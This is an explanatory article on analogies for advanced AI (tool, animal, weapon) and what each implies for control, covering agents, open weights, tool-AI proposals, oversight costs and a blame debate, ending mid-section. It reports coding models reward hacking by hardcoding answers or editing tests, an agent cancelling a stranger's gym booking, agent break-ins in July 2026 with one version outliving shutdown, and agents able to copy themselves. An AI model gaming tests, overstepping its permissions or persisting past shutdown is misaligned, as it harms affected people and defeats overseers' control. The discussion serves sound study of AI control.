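# Comparing advanced AI to tools, pets, munitions, tornadoes and viruses, and what each comparison implies for control

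## How comparisons are used to reason about AI

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to tools, animals, weapons, storms and diseases, among other things, in public debate, in law and in research on the risks of AI. Societies already have ways to control most of these things, or at least to limit the damage they do. Manufacturers test power tools and pay for defective ones, owners keep dogs on leashes, states license explosives, towns build storm shelters and health officials isolate the infected. Someone who accepts one of these comparisons is likely to accept the matching kind of control too, often without a separate argument for why it would work on software.

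The choice of comparison has become a more practical matter as AI systems have begun to act with some independence, because they can now do damage before anyone has looked at what they are doing.

### Agents, weights and access

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow website may read the server's logs, edit some code, run a test, try something else when the test fails, and continue for hours. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one is not an agent in this sense, though both may run on the same model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use a related term, "agentic tool", for a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy while people still set its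 objectives and constraints. They separate this kind of agency from intention and moral responsibility. This distinction is useful for questions of control because an agent with access to a company's files can delete them whether or not it makes sense to speak of its intentions.

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to carry out tasks. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored as a file. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model will do. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and can run the model with enough computing power. Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights at the same time.

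Control over an AI model depends heavily on who has the file containing its weights. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can log those requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models. Its maker can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A user with a copy can run it on a private machine with no log, or retrain it to comply with requests its maker wanted it to refuse. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model has much the same freedom.

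### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy takes a source that has properties A and B and a target that has property A, and concludes that the target probably has B as well. In arguments about AI, the target is an AI system and the source is whatever the speaker compares it to, such as a hammer or a dog. The terms "source" and "target" come from linguistics. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, traces them to George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that people understand abstract matters by mapping concrete ones onto them, and that every such mapping emphasizes some features of the target and hides others. Stone's example is calling AI development a race, which draws attention to speed and away from safety.

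Sharing feature A makes the target more likely to have feature B only if A is related to B, for instance by causing it. Formally, P(B | A), the chance that a thing has B given that it has A, must be higher than P(B | not A). If nine things in ten have B whether or not they have A, learning that the target has A doesn't change the chance that it has B. A single resemblance related to B may therefore be enough to support the conclusion, and adding unrelated ones doesn't strengthen it.

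A dispute about publishing AI research shows how a comparison can fail even when the two things compared share a property. In computer security, disclosing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers, and some people have argued that openness about AI systems with a potential for misuse would help in the same way. In both fields, publication informs attackers and defenders at once. But disclosing a software flaw is safe because the vendor can write a fix and send it to every machine, and no vendor can send out an update that makes people harder to fool with a forged voice. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that AI can exploit social weaknesses, and that these may be much more costly to patch, if anyone can patch them at all.

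A difference that breaks the step from A to B in this way is a disanalogy, but most differences between source and target do not break it. A language model has no fur, for example, but that doesn't matter if someone compares it to a dog to ask who should pay for the damage it causes. The same difference can also invalidate one inference but not another. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong in itself, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair for the metaphor as a whole, but the particular inferences people draw from it can still be plainly wrong, and regulators act on those inferences.

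### Predictability, spread, recoverability and control

For questions of control, a comparison has to hold up on three properties in particular.

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what something will do, either in a single case or as a rate over many cases. An insurer can predict fairly closely how many houses in a large city will burn next year without knowing which ones. That rate is enough to set a premium or decide how many fire engines to buy, but a rate is much less useful to an administrator deciding whether to give one AI agent access to one database tonight. Rates also hold only while conditions stay roughly the same, so a failure rate from a laboratory test may be a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in a new job with new software.

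Spread is how a thing, or the ability to make it, comes to exist in more places. A second lathe has to be built, whereas a second copy of a model requires only a download and the hardware to run it. The ability to make a thing can also spread without the thing itself. If a laboratory publishes its training method, a competitor may build a similar model without access to the original weights.

Recoverability covers both whether people can stop something after it fails and whether they can undo the harm. A provider can often stop a hosted agent within seconds of noticing a problem. If the agent has already deleted a folder, people can restore it from a backup, but if it has posted patients' medical records on a public site, stopping it doesn't undo the patients' loss of privacy.

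Control is the power to decide what a thing may do, to stop it and to correct what it did. Comparisons differ in who holds this power, when they can use it and how. A dog's owner holds it during a walk, using a leash. A licensing office holds it before a sale, when it can refuse a permit. The provider of a hosted AI model can intervene at any time while the model runs. The maker of an open-weight model has the best chance to intervene before release, because most of the power to stop a given copy then passes to whoever is running it. A comparison does practical harm when it leads people to rely on someone who, in the case of AI, does not have this power or has already lost it.

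### From comparison to policy

Maas's survey for LawAI collects 55 analogies for AI and lists the policy concerns each one raises. It sorts the analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The same system could be called a tool, an animal, a weapon or a critical strategic asset, but each term raises different concerns. "Tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering. "Animal" raises the questions of who is responsible for something that acts partly on its own and whether it deserves protection from abuse. "Weapon" brings in the laws of war, proliferation and the risk of terror attacks. "Critical strategic asset", with nuclear weapons as the model, brings in races between states.

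Comparisons affect lawyers most directly, because courts often decide new cases by likening them to old ones. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and LawAI notes that the legal consequences of these comparisons differ greatly. If a US court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it might get some of the protection that online services have from liability for other people's content. If the court likens it to an author instead, the company may be liable for the chatbot's false statements.

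A metaphor can also hide an option. *Metaphors for AI*, a 2026 overview of research on the subject from Making Science Public, describes a response to a headline in which the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, asked whether people should move to a different path instead. Guardrails keep a vehicle on the road it has already taken, so people who argue about how strong they should be are no longer discussing whether to take a different road.

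### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the future of AI, objected in 2024 to most of the analogies he had met in discussions of AI risk. He thinks people pick analogies for the image they evoke, and listeners then mistake the image for a model of how AI works. His examples include Geoffrey Hinton's comparison to nuclear war and a remark that AI is like an engineered virus, harder and harder to contain once it gets out. Barnett argues that such remarks establish almost nothing about real systems but give audiences the impression that somebody has worked out the details. Speakers also choose their analogies selectively. One compared AI to a lion cub that might maul its keeper as an adult, but could just as easily have chosen a golden retriever.

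Barnett's more technical example is the use of evolution to argue that training may produce an AI whose aims differ from what its trainers rewarded. Some researchers cite humans as a precedent, since natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants but produced people who mostly do not try to have as many as possible. Barnett grants that this shows a mismatch is possible, but he sees no reason to prefer evolution to a comparison with how one person learns within a lifetime when judging whether a mismatch is likely. He also cites a criticism by Quintin Pope, another writer on AI, who argues that people in the ancestral world and people today are more like two separate training runs than one trained system in two settings, because each person learns afresh from birth. Pope concludes that they cannot show how a single trained system behaves after its surroundings change.

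Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new concept, evoke a picture, or serve as a case in a reference class, meaning a set of cases similar enough to count together. The first two uses are acceptable to him as long as nobody treats them as arguments. A reference class can supply evidence in the form of a base rate, which is the share of cases in which an event happened. But he considers this evidence weak until someone has searched for all the relevant cases without favouring the ones that suit the conclusion. For example, a biologist who wants to know how often imported species become pests has to count the imports that died out as well as those that became pests, such as Australia's rabbits.

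Critics replied that Barnett's alternative to analogy is more like analogy than it seems. Barnett expected AI systems to grow up inside human society, learn from human data and face constant inspection and selection by people, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic answered that this is also an intuition, with no explicit mechanism and few concrete predictions, and that even the word "straightforward" relies on a picture of moving in a straight line. With an analogy, the critic argued, everyone can at least see what the argument is. The critic added that counting cases still requires judgment, because people can always dispute which cases belong in the class.

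Another critic argued that most people need something concrete, so a writer who gives up analogies will lose to one who uses them. The critic recommended pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI lies between them and why. Barnett was unconvinced, because speakers tend to choose a weak rival. In the interview he had criticised, the alternative was a map application, which he thought few informed optimists would accept as a statement of their position. Pairing probably works best when someone who believes in the rival analogy chooses it.

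Barnett seems right about comparisons that only offer a picture, but less right about arguments that spell out how the two things are alike. Nobody can check whether AI "is like" a virus, but an engineer can find out whether copies of a given model will multiply because each running copy can start another.

### Does the wording change decisions?

Psychologists have tested whether metaphors sway people's choices, though the best-known tests concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders,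 who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (finding root causes, better schools, less poverty). Among students who read the beast version, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. When asked which part of the text had influenced them most, nearly all the students pointed to the statistics, and only 15 (3%) pointed to the metaphor.

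In further experiments, changing a single word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a similar gap. When participants had to choose which aspect of the problem to investigate, 40% of the beast readers and 22% of the virus readers chose policing or prisons, so the metaphor affected which facts people looked for. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading had no effect, and neither did a metaphor in the last sentence of the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers fit later information into a frame set by an early metaphor. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up two years later, found the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

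In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, an independent team, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), found no effect of the metaphor. They noted that the Addison text was full of other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", and that the original experiments had no neutral version for comparison. They added one ("crime is a problem"), wrote a version without the supporting metaphors, and ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. The first three experiments had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect, but they designed the fourth to be large enough to detect one.

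In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded with new data and a reanalysis of that fourth experiment. Much of their case depends on how one of the five policy options, neighbourhood watch programmes, is classified. In 2011, 35 raters placed it slightly on the enforcement side, at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a larger group placed it at 37. If it is counted as enforcement, the two teams' combined data suggest that the virus wording made people more favourable to enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. The original pattern returns, much reduced, if it is counted as reform, so the result is not strong. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform, and those who read the beast wording again favoured enforcement more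 often.

| Test | Participants | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, metaphor throughout | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, both teams' data, watch programmes as reform | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options only | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% | 7.6 |

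The overall levels are not comparable, because people answered in different ways and from different lists, but the gap has clearly shrunk. In 2011 the pair described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In their two-option test of 2015, the parties differed by 22 points, about three times the effect of the wording. Most likely, a single word shifts a few people's views slightly. None of these experiments dealt with AI, and the participants spent only a few minutes on a fictional city. Officials who work on a bill for months may be harder to sway with one word, but they may also have settled on their metaphor long before they started drafting. Direct evidence is scarce, and Making Science Public found no academic analysis devoted to the metaphors of AI safety and security.

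### The comparisons Americans make

There is much better evidence about which comparisons the public uses. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 people in the United States between May 2023 and August 2024, roughly a thousand in each of twelve months. The samples matched the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The team discarded answers that looked chatbot-written, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty main metaphors.

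"Tool" and "brain" were the most common comparisons, at about 10% each, followed by "search engine" at 9%. Animals, mostly pets and creatures in training, made up 2%, and "thief" 0.5%, or 57 people. None of the twenty groups is a weapon, natural disaster or disease. Those comparisons seem to come mainly from specialists and campaigners, although some may be among the roughly one in ten answers that fitted no group.

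The team also scored every metaphor automatically for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness they used a language model to estimate how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

score = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

A score above zero counted as human-like. "AI is a teacher" passes because "he is a teacher" is far more likely than "it is a teacher". The warmth and competence scores reflect how close each answer was in meaning to lists of warm and cold, competent and incompetent words. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The scoring is rough in places. For example, it rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

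The metaphors people used also correlated with how much they trusted AI. Demographic details and frequency of AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised the figure to 21%. People who thought of AI as a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who thought of it as a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. Someone who already trusts a chatbot may well describe it as a "friend". The researchers still worry that grander metaphors could encourage people to rely on AI too much, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god".

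## AI as a tool

Calling something a tool suggests, reassuringly, that people control what it does and are responsible for the result. Whether this is true of an AI agent depends on what counts as a tool.

### Tools, automatic machines and agents

For questions of control, a tool is something whose effects follow from its design and its user's aims, so someone who knows both can roughly predict what will happen. Whether a hammer drives in a nail or hits the carpenter's thumb, the weight of its head and the carpenter's swing explain the result.

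A thermostat is an automatic machine because it keeps working when nobody is home. It follows a rule its designer set in advance, such as turning on the boiler when the room falls below 19°C. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat won't look for another way to heat the room. An agent might, because it works out its own steps towards a result.

A route planner is harder to classify. The driver supplies a destination, and the software searches far more routes than a person could and may find one the driver would never have thought of. But it only shows the route on a screen, and a person still drives and can ignore the advice.

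Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "fix the failing tests". Tests are short programs that check whether other code gives the right answers. The programmer wants the agent to repair the faulty code, but there are quicker ways to make the tests pass. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the report it published with that 2025 model) describes the model occasionally writing the expected answers straight into the code, or altering the tests to match the code's output. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, quotes the card and points out that neither the users nor Anthropic's engineers had asked for this behavior. No one could have predicted it just from knowing what the programmer wanted.

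| Thing | What the user supplies | Where the steps come from | What carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The aim and every blow | The user | The user |
| Thermostat | A temperature | A rule the designer fixed | The machine |
| Route planner | A destination | The program's search | The driver |
| Coding agent | A wanted result | The model, step by step | The agent |

A chatbot and a coding agent may share the same weights, so whether a model works as a tool or an agent depends largely on what people have connected it to, which they can change in an afternoon.

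### The argument and its premises

People who call AI a tool in debates about risk usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Tools have no aims of their own.
2. AI is a tool.
3. So harm from AI comes only from bad users or bad design.
4. So controlling AI means training users and testing products.

Before today's agents existed, the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, defended the first premise in a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark. It argued that machines have no values, so people have to tell them what to value and how much. It also argued that only living things can have preferences, and that machines depend on people to operate and have an off switch.

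Much of that may be true, but it doesn't support the third step, because "aim" has two meanings. It can mean something a creature cares about, or a result that a system keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach. A guided missile doesn't care about its target, but it changes course to follow it. Perhaps no machine has aims in the first sense. But the conclusion that harm can come only from users or design flaws requires machines to lack aims in the second sense too, and coding agents clearly have them.

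The second premise is true of a route planner and mostly true of a chatbot, but whether it is true of an agent is the question in dispute. People also say "AI is a tool" to mean that we should treat AI as one, but that is a recommendation and isn't evidence of how an agent behaves.

*AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a small case that tests the third step. A user asked an agent to move them up the waiting list for a gym session. The gym's booking software did not enforce the restrictions it displayed, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation without being told to. One could still blame the design of the agent or the gym's website, but "bad design" would then cover anything that goes wrong, which doesn't help a tester know what to look for. CSIRO adds that rules such as "don't cancel other people's bookings" may help, but nobody can predict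 every route a capable agent might discover.

This weakens the fourth step without destroying it. Testing a drill works well because the drill behaves much the same way in the laboratory and at home. As SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes, the same input to an AI agent does not necessarily lead to the same output every time, so a test can only estimate a rate. Suppose an agent completes n trial tasks without a harmful act. If its true rate of harmful acts is p, the chance of such a clean record is

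(1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI agent has a 3% chance of acting harmfully on each task, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 trials will show no harmful acts. A company that ran 10,000 tasks a day after 100 harmless trials could not rule out about 300 harmful acts a day, even if the real tasks resembled the trial ones. More trials narrow the range of plausible rates. Training users also helps, but less than it does with a chainsaw, because an agent's user is often somewhere else when the harmful step happens.

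### Karnofsky's "tool AI"

If agents are the difficulty, developers could choose not to build them. The best-known early proposal of this kind is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the safety of future superhuman AI. The institute wanted to work out in advance which goals such an AI should have. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built one, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the goals. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer design.

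Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the result. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent executes A. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this and that a superhuman AI probably would too.

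Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could treat its data set D as fixed and recommend gathering more. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply the institute's theory of safe goals, so the sensible precaution was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute, but it also means that tool AI protects people only if someone has the power to provide that security.

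### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered that most of the difficulty lies in the step "summarize this for the user." If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and doctors might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could require explanations that people find convincing, but the program would then search for whatever convinces people. Yudkowsky argued that designing such a tool safely would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent.

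He also disputed the claim that software naturally gives advice. Computers move data around in memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval. People notice the software that makes suggestions because that is the part they interact with.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, concentrated on competition. Someone who has to approve every action slows the whole process down. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time and the software becomes k times faster, the process as a whole speeds up by a factor of

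1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading system in which human oversight takes up half the time. Making the software a hundred times faster, or a million, can't make that system more than twice as fast. A rival who removes the person has no such limit. Oversight can also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that allowed people to play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, on Gwern's account, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

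Gwern also claims that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same effort. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so in principle it need never do worse, though Gwern grants that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. One critic replied that tools and agents are specialized for different work, and that most of a system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict fixed data, with agency a comparatively small addition.

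*Tools want to become agents* also considers a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan that stays within the user's own resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone on the staff. An honest answer might therefore be to run the AI as an agent.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Gwern was right about what people would build. In an essay on how dangerous AI might arise, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio noted that the language models of the time had little or no agency. He added that Auto-GPT, a program that let a model pursue a goal over many steps, had shown how people could change that. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. *If Anyone Builds It* cites his statement and similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and says companies are building agents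 because users want them and investors are excited about them.

Agents for ordinary consumers followed. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026) discusses them alongside the summer's security incidents and says the law can deal with many of their mistakes, but that the questions are harder when delegation turns into loss of control. Meta's agent is called Muse and OpenAI's agents are called Dots. Both companies and others in the industry are competing to make their agents seem lovable and less threatening.

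Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Current agents get much of their knowledge from predicting text, which fits the critic's view, but they then improve through further training on tasks, which fits Gwern's view.

A version of Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing survives in language models. The model produces text, and when the text contains a command, a different program runs it. A developer can require a person's approval before the command runs, and some coding agents do ask for it. But connecting the model directly to the program that runs its commands takes only a few lines of code. Approval also becomes tedious on a long task, because the result of each action feeds into the next calculation and a person may have to approve hundreds of steps. People tend to read the later requests less carefully.

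### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed current defence of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They present this as three distinct claims, which the slogan that AI is a tool conflates: a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

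In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on how the software works inside than on the institutions around it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. New methods turn into products, and products change habits and workplaces, at different speeds, and the two expect the full economic effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people and organizations to stay in charge, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's jobs. They recommend policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

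The word "normal" has caused confusion. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explained that it doesn't put AI on a level with a hammer or a toothbrush. He added that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Later that year, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) disputed the idea that AI inherently leads to replacing workers. They argue that researchers and companies could put more effort into systems that help people work together, and that the current bias towards automation comes partly from the culture of computer science. This also bears on Gwern's argument, since economic pressure towards agents is real but people still decide how far to go along with it.

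Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents. They say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They also say they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating a model, as opposed to deploying it widely. They think other parts of the framework held up, noting that the public learned about badly behaved agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their tracks.

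They now say that known methods would have prevented the break-in at the software company Hugging Face, but that keeping control of more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research, better software and changes in how companies work. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. This position is less reassuring than the 2025 essay, which said that staying in control would require neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. The claim that "we can remain in control" now describes what companies could achieve with more effort than they had been making.

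### Does calling AI an agent excuse its makers?

Other defenders of the tool view care most about blame. In *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. She describes three ways of seeing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and argues that the first two credit machines with agency they don't have. An agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct, which she argues current machines can't do. In her view, speaking as if machines had agency takes it away from human beings and in effect hands it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

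Margaryan's definition is respectable, and it gives a good reason not to put an AI system on trial. It doesn't help much in choosing safeguards, because software without intentions can still delete files.

The break-ins made the dispute over blame more urgent. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who start by asking why a model behaved as it did risk helping the company defend itself. They would first examine the people who set the goals, loosened the rules and saw the warnings. They propose calling what went wrong "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, makes a similar case in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026). Desai argues that only humans go rogue, and that headlines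 about rogue agents suggest there was little the companies could have done.

The critics have a strong case on responsibility. A company that gives software a goal, a set of passwords and an internet connection should have to answer for those decisions, even if the software then does something surprising. But the company's responsibility doesn't show that the software behaves like a tool. Desai's own explanation is that developers who fail to specify the limits of what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it pursues every option to reach its goal. Most people who favor the word "agent" would describe an agent the same way.

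In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever plan is in the text they are given and can't judge whether it has become absurd. They argue that a model would need that ability to go rogue. They may be right, though it's hard to see what experiment would show that a model only imitates second thoughts. Software that can't question its instructions may also be no safer for the people it affects than software that has rejected them.

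Ranjit Singh's account in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) lets a company treat its software as an agent when planning safeguards while still answering for everything the software does. He uses the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose its course of action, which a company has granted and can narrow. The builders and deployers remain responsible for keeping the agent within its limits, even when nobody anticipated the course it chose. He argues that evidence of a failure has to reach someone with the authority to stop the work, and that adding reviewers doesn't achieve this if each of them sees only one task.

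### Building a tool on purpose

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that AI companies are making a mistake by building agents. They argue that nobody knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that self-preservation or power can be useful for achieving almost any goal. Their alternative, called Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. Karnofsky had thought advanced AI would take the form of tool mode by default, whereas Bengio and colleagues think engineers have to design for it and then protect it.

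The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by estimating how probable an answer is given those theories. Both track their uncertainty, so the system should not sound sure of one theory when several fit the data. Several safeguards aim to prevent the system from developing agency. The training objective does not depend on interactions with the real world, so the system is not rewarded for influencing people. It can also make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. Otherwise, an election forecast could change how people vote and thereby make the forecast come true.

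Bengio and colleagues see three uses for such a system: helping scientists, helping researchers build more advanced AI safely, and checking the work of agents. For the last of these, an agent proposes an action and the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm. The action goes ahead only if

P(harm | action, situation) < the level of risk people have agreed to accept

An agent with this guardrail is still an agent, but the guardrail can overrule its decisions. This partly answers Gwern, because a software check is much faster than a human one and so is less of a disadvantage in a race. However, someone has to define harm, the estimates have to be good in situations unlike those in the data, and competitors can leave the guardrail out.

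The proposal is a research plan. Its central claim is that more computing power would make such a system safer as well as more accurate, which depends on training approaching the single best solution its objective allows. Keep The Future Human, an essay that also favours tool AI, proposes rules to address what design can't. These are like Karnofsky's security measures, but on a much larger scale: society would prevent the development of uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while building many other kinds of AI. The essay argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI.

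### Three tests of a tool

A tool does nothing when its user puts it down. The same is true of a chatbot, since the model computes nothing for a user between messages. An agent, however, may work through the night after its user has gone to bed. Someone can still stop it, but this takes a separate action, and whoever does it must know what is running and where. OpenAI shut down the research models on July 23, 2026, after the break-ins, but Nguyen and colleagues report that on July 29 it found one last version still running.

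Tools also do not copy themselves. Chatbots don't either, although people can copy their weights. An agent that can only edit a spreadsheet can't copy itself, but one with permission to start programs on rented computers may be able to start more agents. If it can also read the file containing its weights, it has what it needs to make a full copy. An owner who thinks of an agent as a tool would have no reason to check for either permission.

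An agent differs most from a tool in finding its own means to an end. A chatbot does some of this when it suggests a plan, but the plan has no effect until a person acts on it. This protection weakens as people stop checking the plans, much as drivers stop questioning the route on the dashboard. Agents are designed to choose the steps themselves, because people use them to avoid working those steps out. The person who wanted a place in the gym session got this kind of help, at the expense of whoever had booked it first.

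## AI as a pet, a working animal or a wild animal

Animals, unlike tools, work out for themselves how to get something done. A shepherd tells a sheepdog to bring in the flock, and the dog decides which way to run. People have lived and worked with animals for thousands of years without sharing their aims or understanding their brains, which makes an animal an attractive comparison for an AI agent. The precautions this comparison suggests depend on whether the agent is likened to a spaniel or a tiger.

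### Domesticated, tamed and wild animals

A domesticated animal comes from a population that people have changed by breeding over many generations. A golden retriever puppy, for example, is inclined to get on with people before any training. A tamed animal is a single wild animal that has grown used to people, like a lion raised by hand. Its cubs will be wild unless someone raises them by hand too. A wild animal has been neither domesticated nor tamed.

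Dog owners rely on breeding and training, and most will leave the dog in the kitchen with the family. A lion's keeper can rely only on training, so a sensible one keeps watching the lion even if it has been gentle so far. A zoo puts bars between its tiger and the visitors, so their safety doesn't depend on the tiger's good nature. Two people can therefore agree that an AI agent acts for itself and still recommend very different controls, depending on which animal they have in mind.

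### Darling's argument

The fullest case for the animal comparison is in Kate Darling's *The New Breed* (2021), a book about robots by a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Darling thinks comparing robots to humans is a mistake because it leads people to overrate machines and ask odd questions about who is to blame for harm. Her main complaint is that it makes replacing workers look inevitable, when it is a design choice. Animals, like robots, can sense, decide, act and learn, and people have mostly used them for jobs that people do badly. Oxen pull ploughs, for example, and pigeons carry messages.

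In southern Africa, birds called honeyguides lead Yao villagers to bees' nests. The villagers open the nest and take the honey, and the bird eats the exposed comb and grubs. Darling uses this partnership to show how people can gain from a creature whose abilities differ from theirs. It also shows that partners don't need to share an aim, as long as the same act serves both. The villagers don't control the honeyguide and don't need to, because a small bird that loses interest can't do them much harm, whereas an AI agent with a company's passwords can do the company a lot of harm.

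Darling acknowledges that robots differ from animals. In her view, a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender, and animals handle unexpected situations better than any machine. Her book is mainly about physical robots, but she thinks much of it applies to AI more broadly. Courts in the 15th century put animals on trial and appointed lawyers for them. According to the magazine InsideHook, Darling worries that proposals to hold robots accountable repeat that mistake.

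An earlier essay, Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, is by a former animal trainer who studies how people use AI. The trainer points out that a dog can learn to sit for treats without understanding an idea like "good", and that engineers train AI systems with rewards in much the same way. The trainer also suggests telling Tesla owners that their car's autopilot has the mind of a worm, so that they keep their hands on the wheel. The choice of species matters because a worm makes people trust the software less by suggesting that it is stupid, and a tiger does so by suggesting that it is dangerous.

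### The fox experiment

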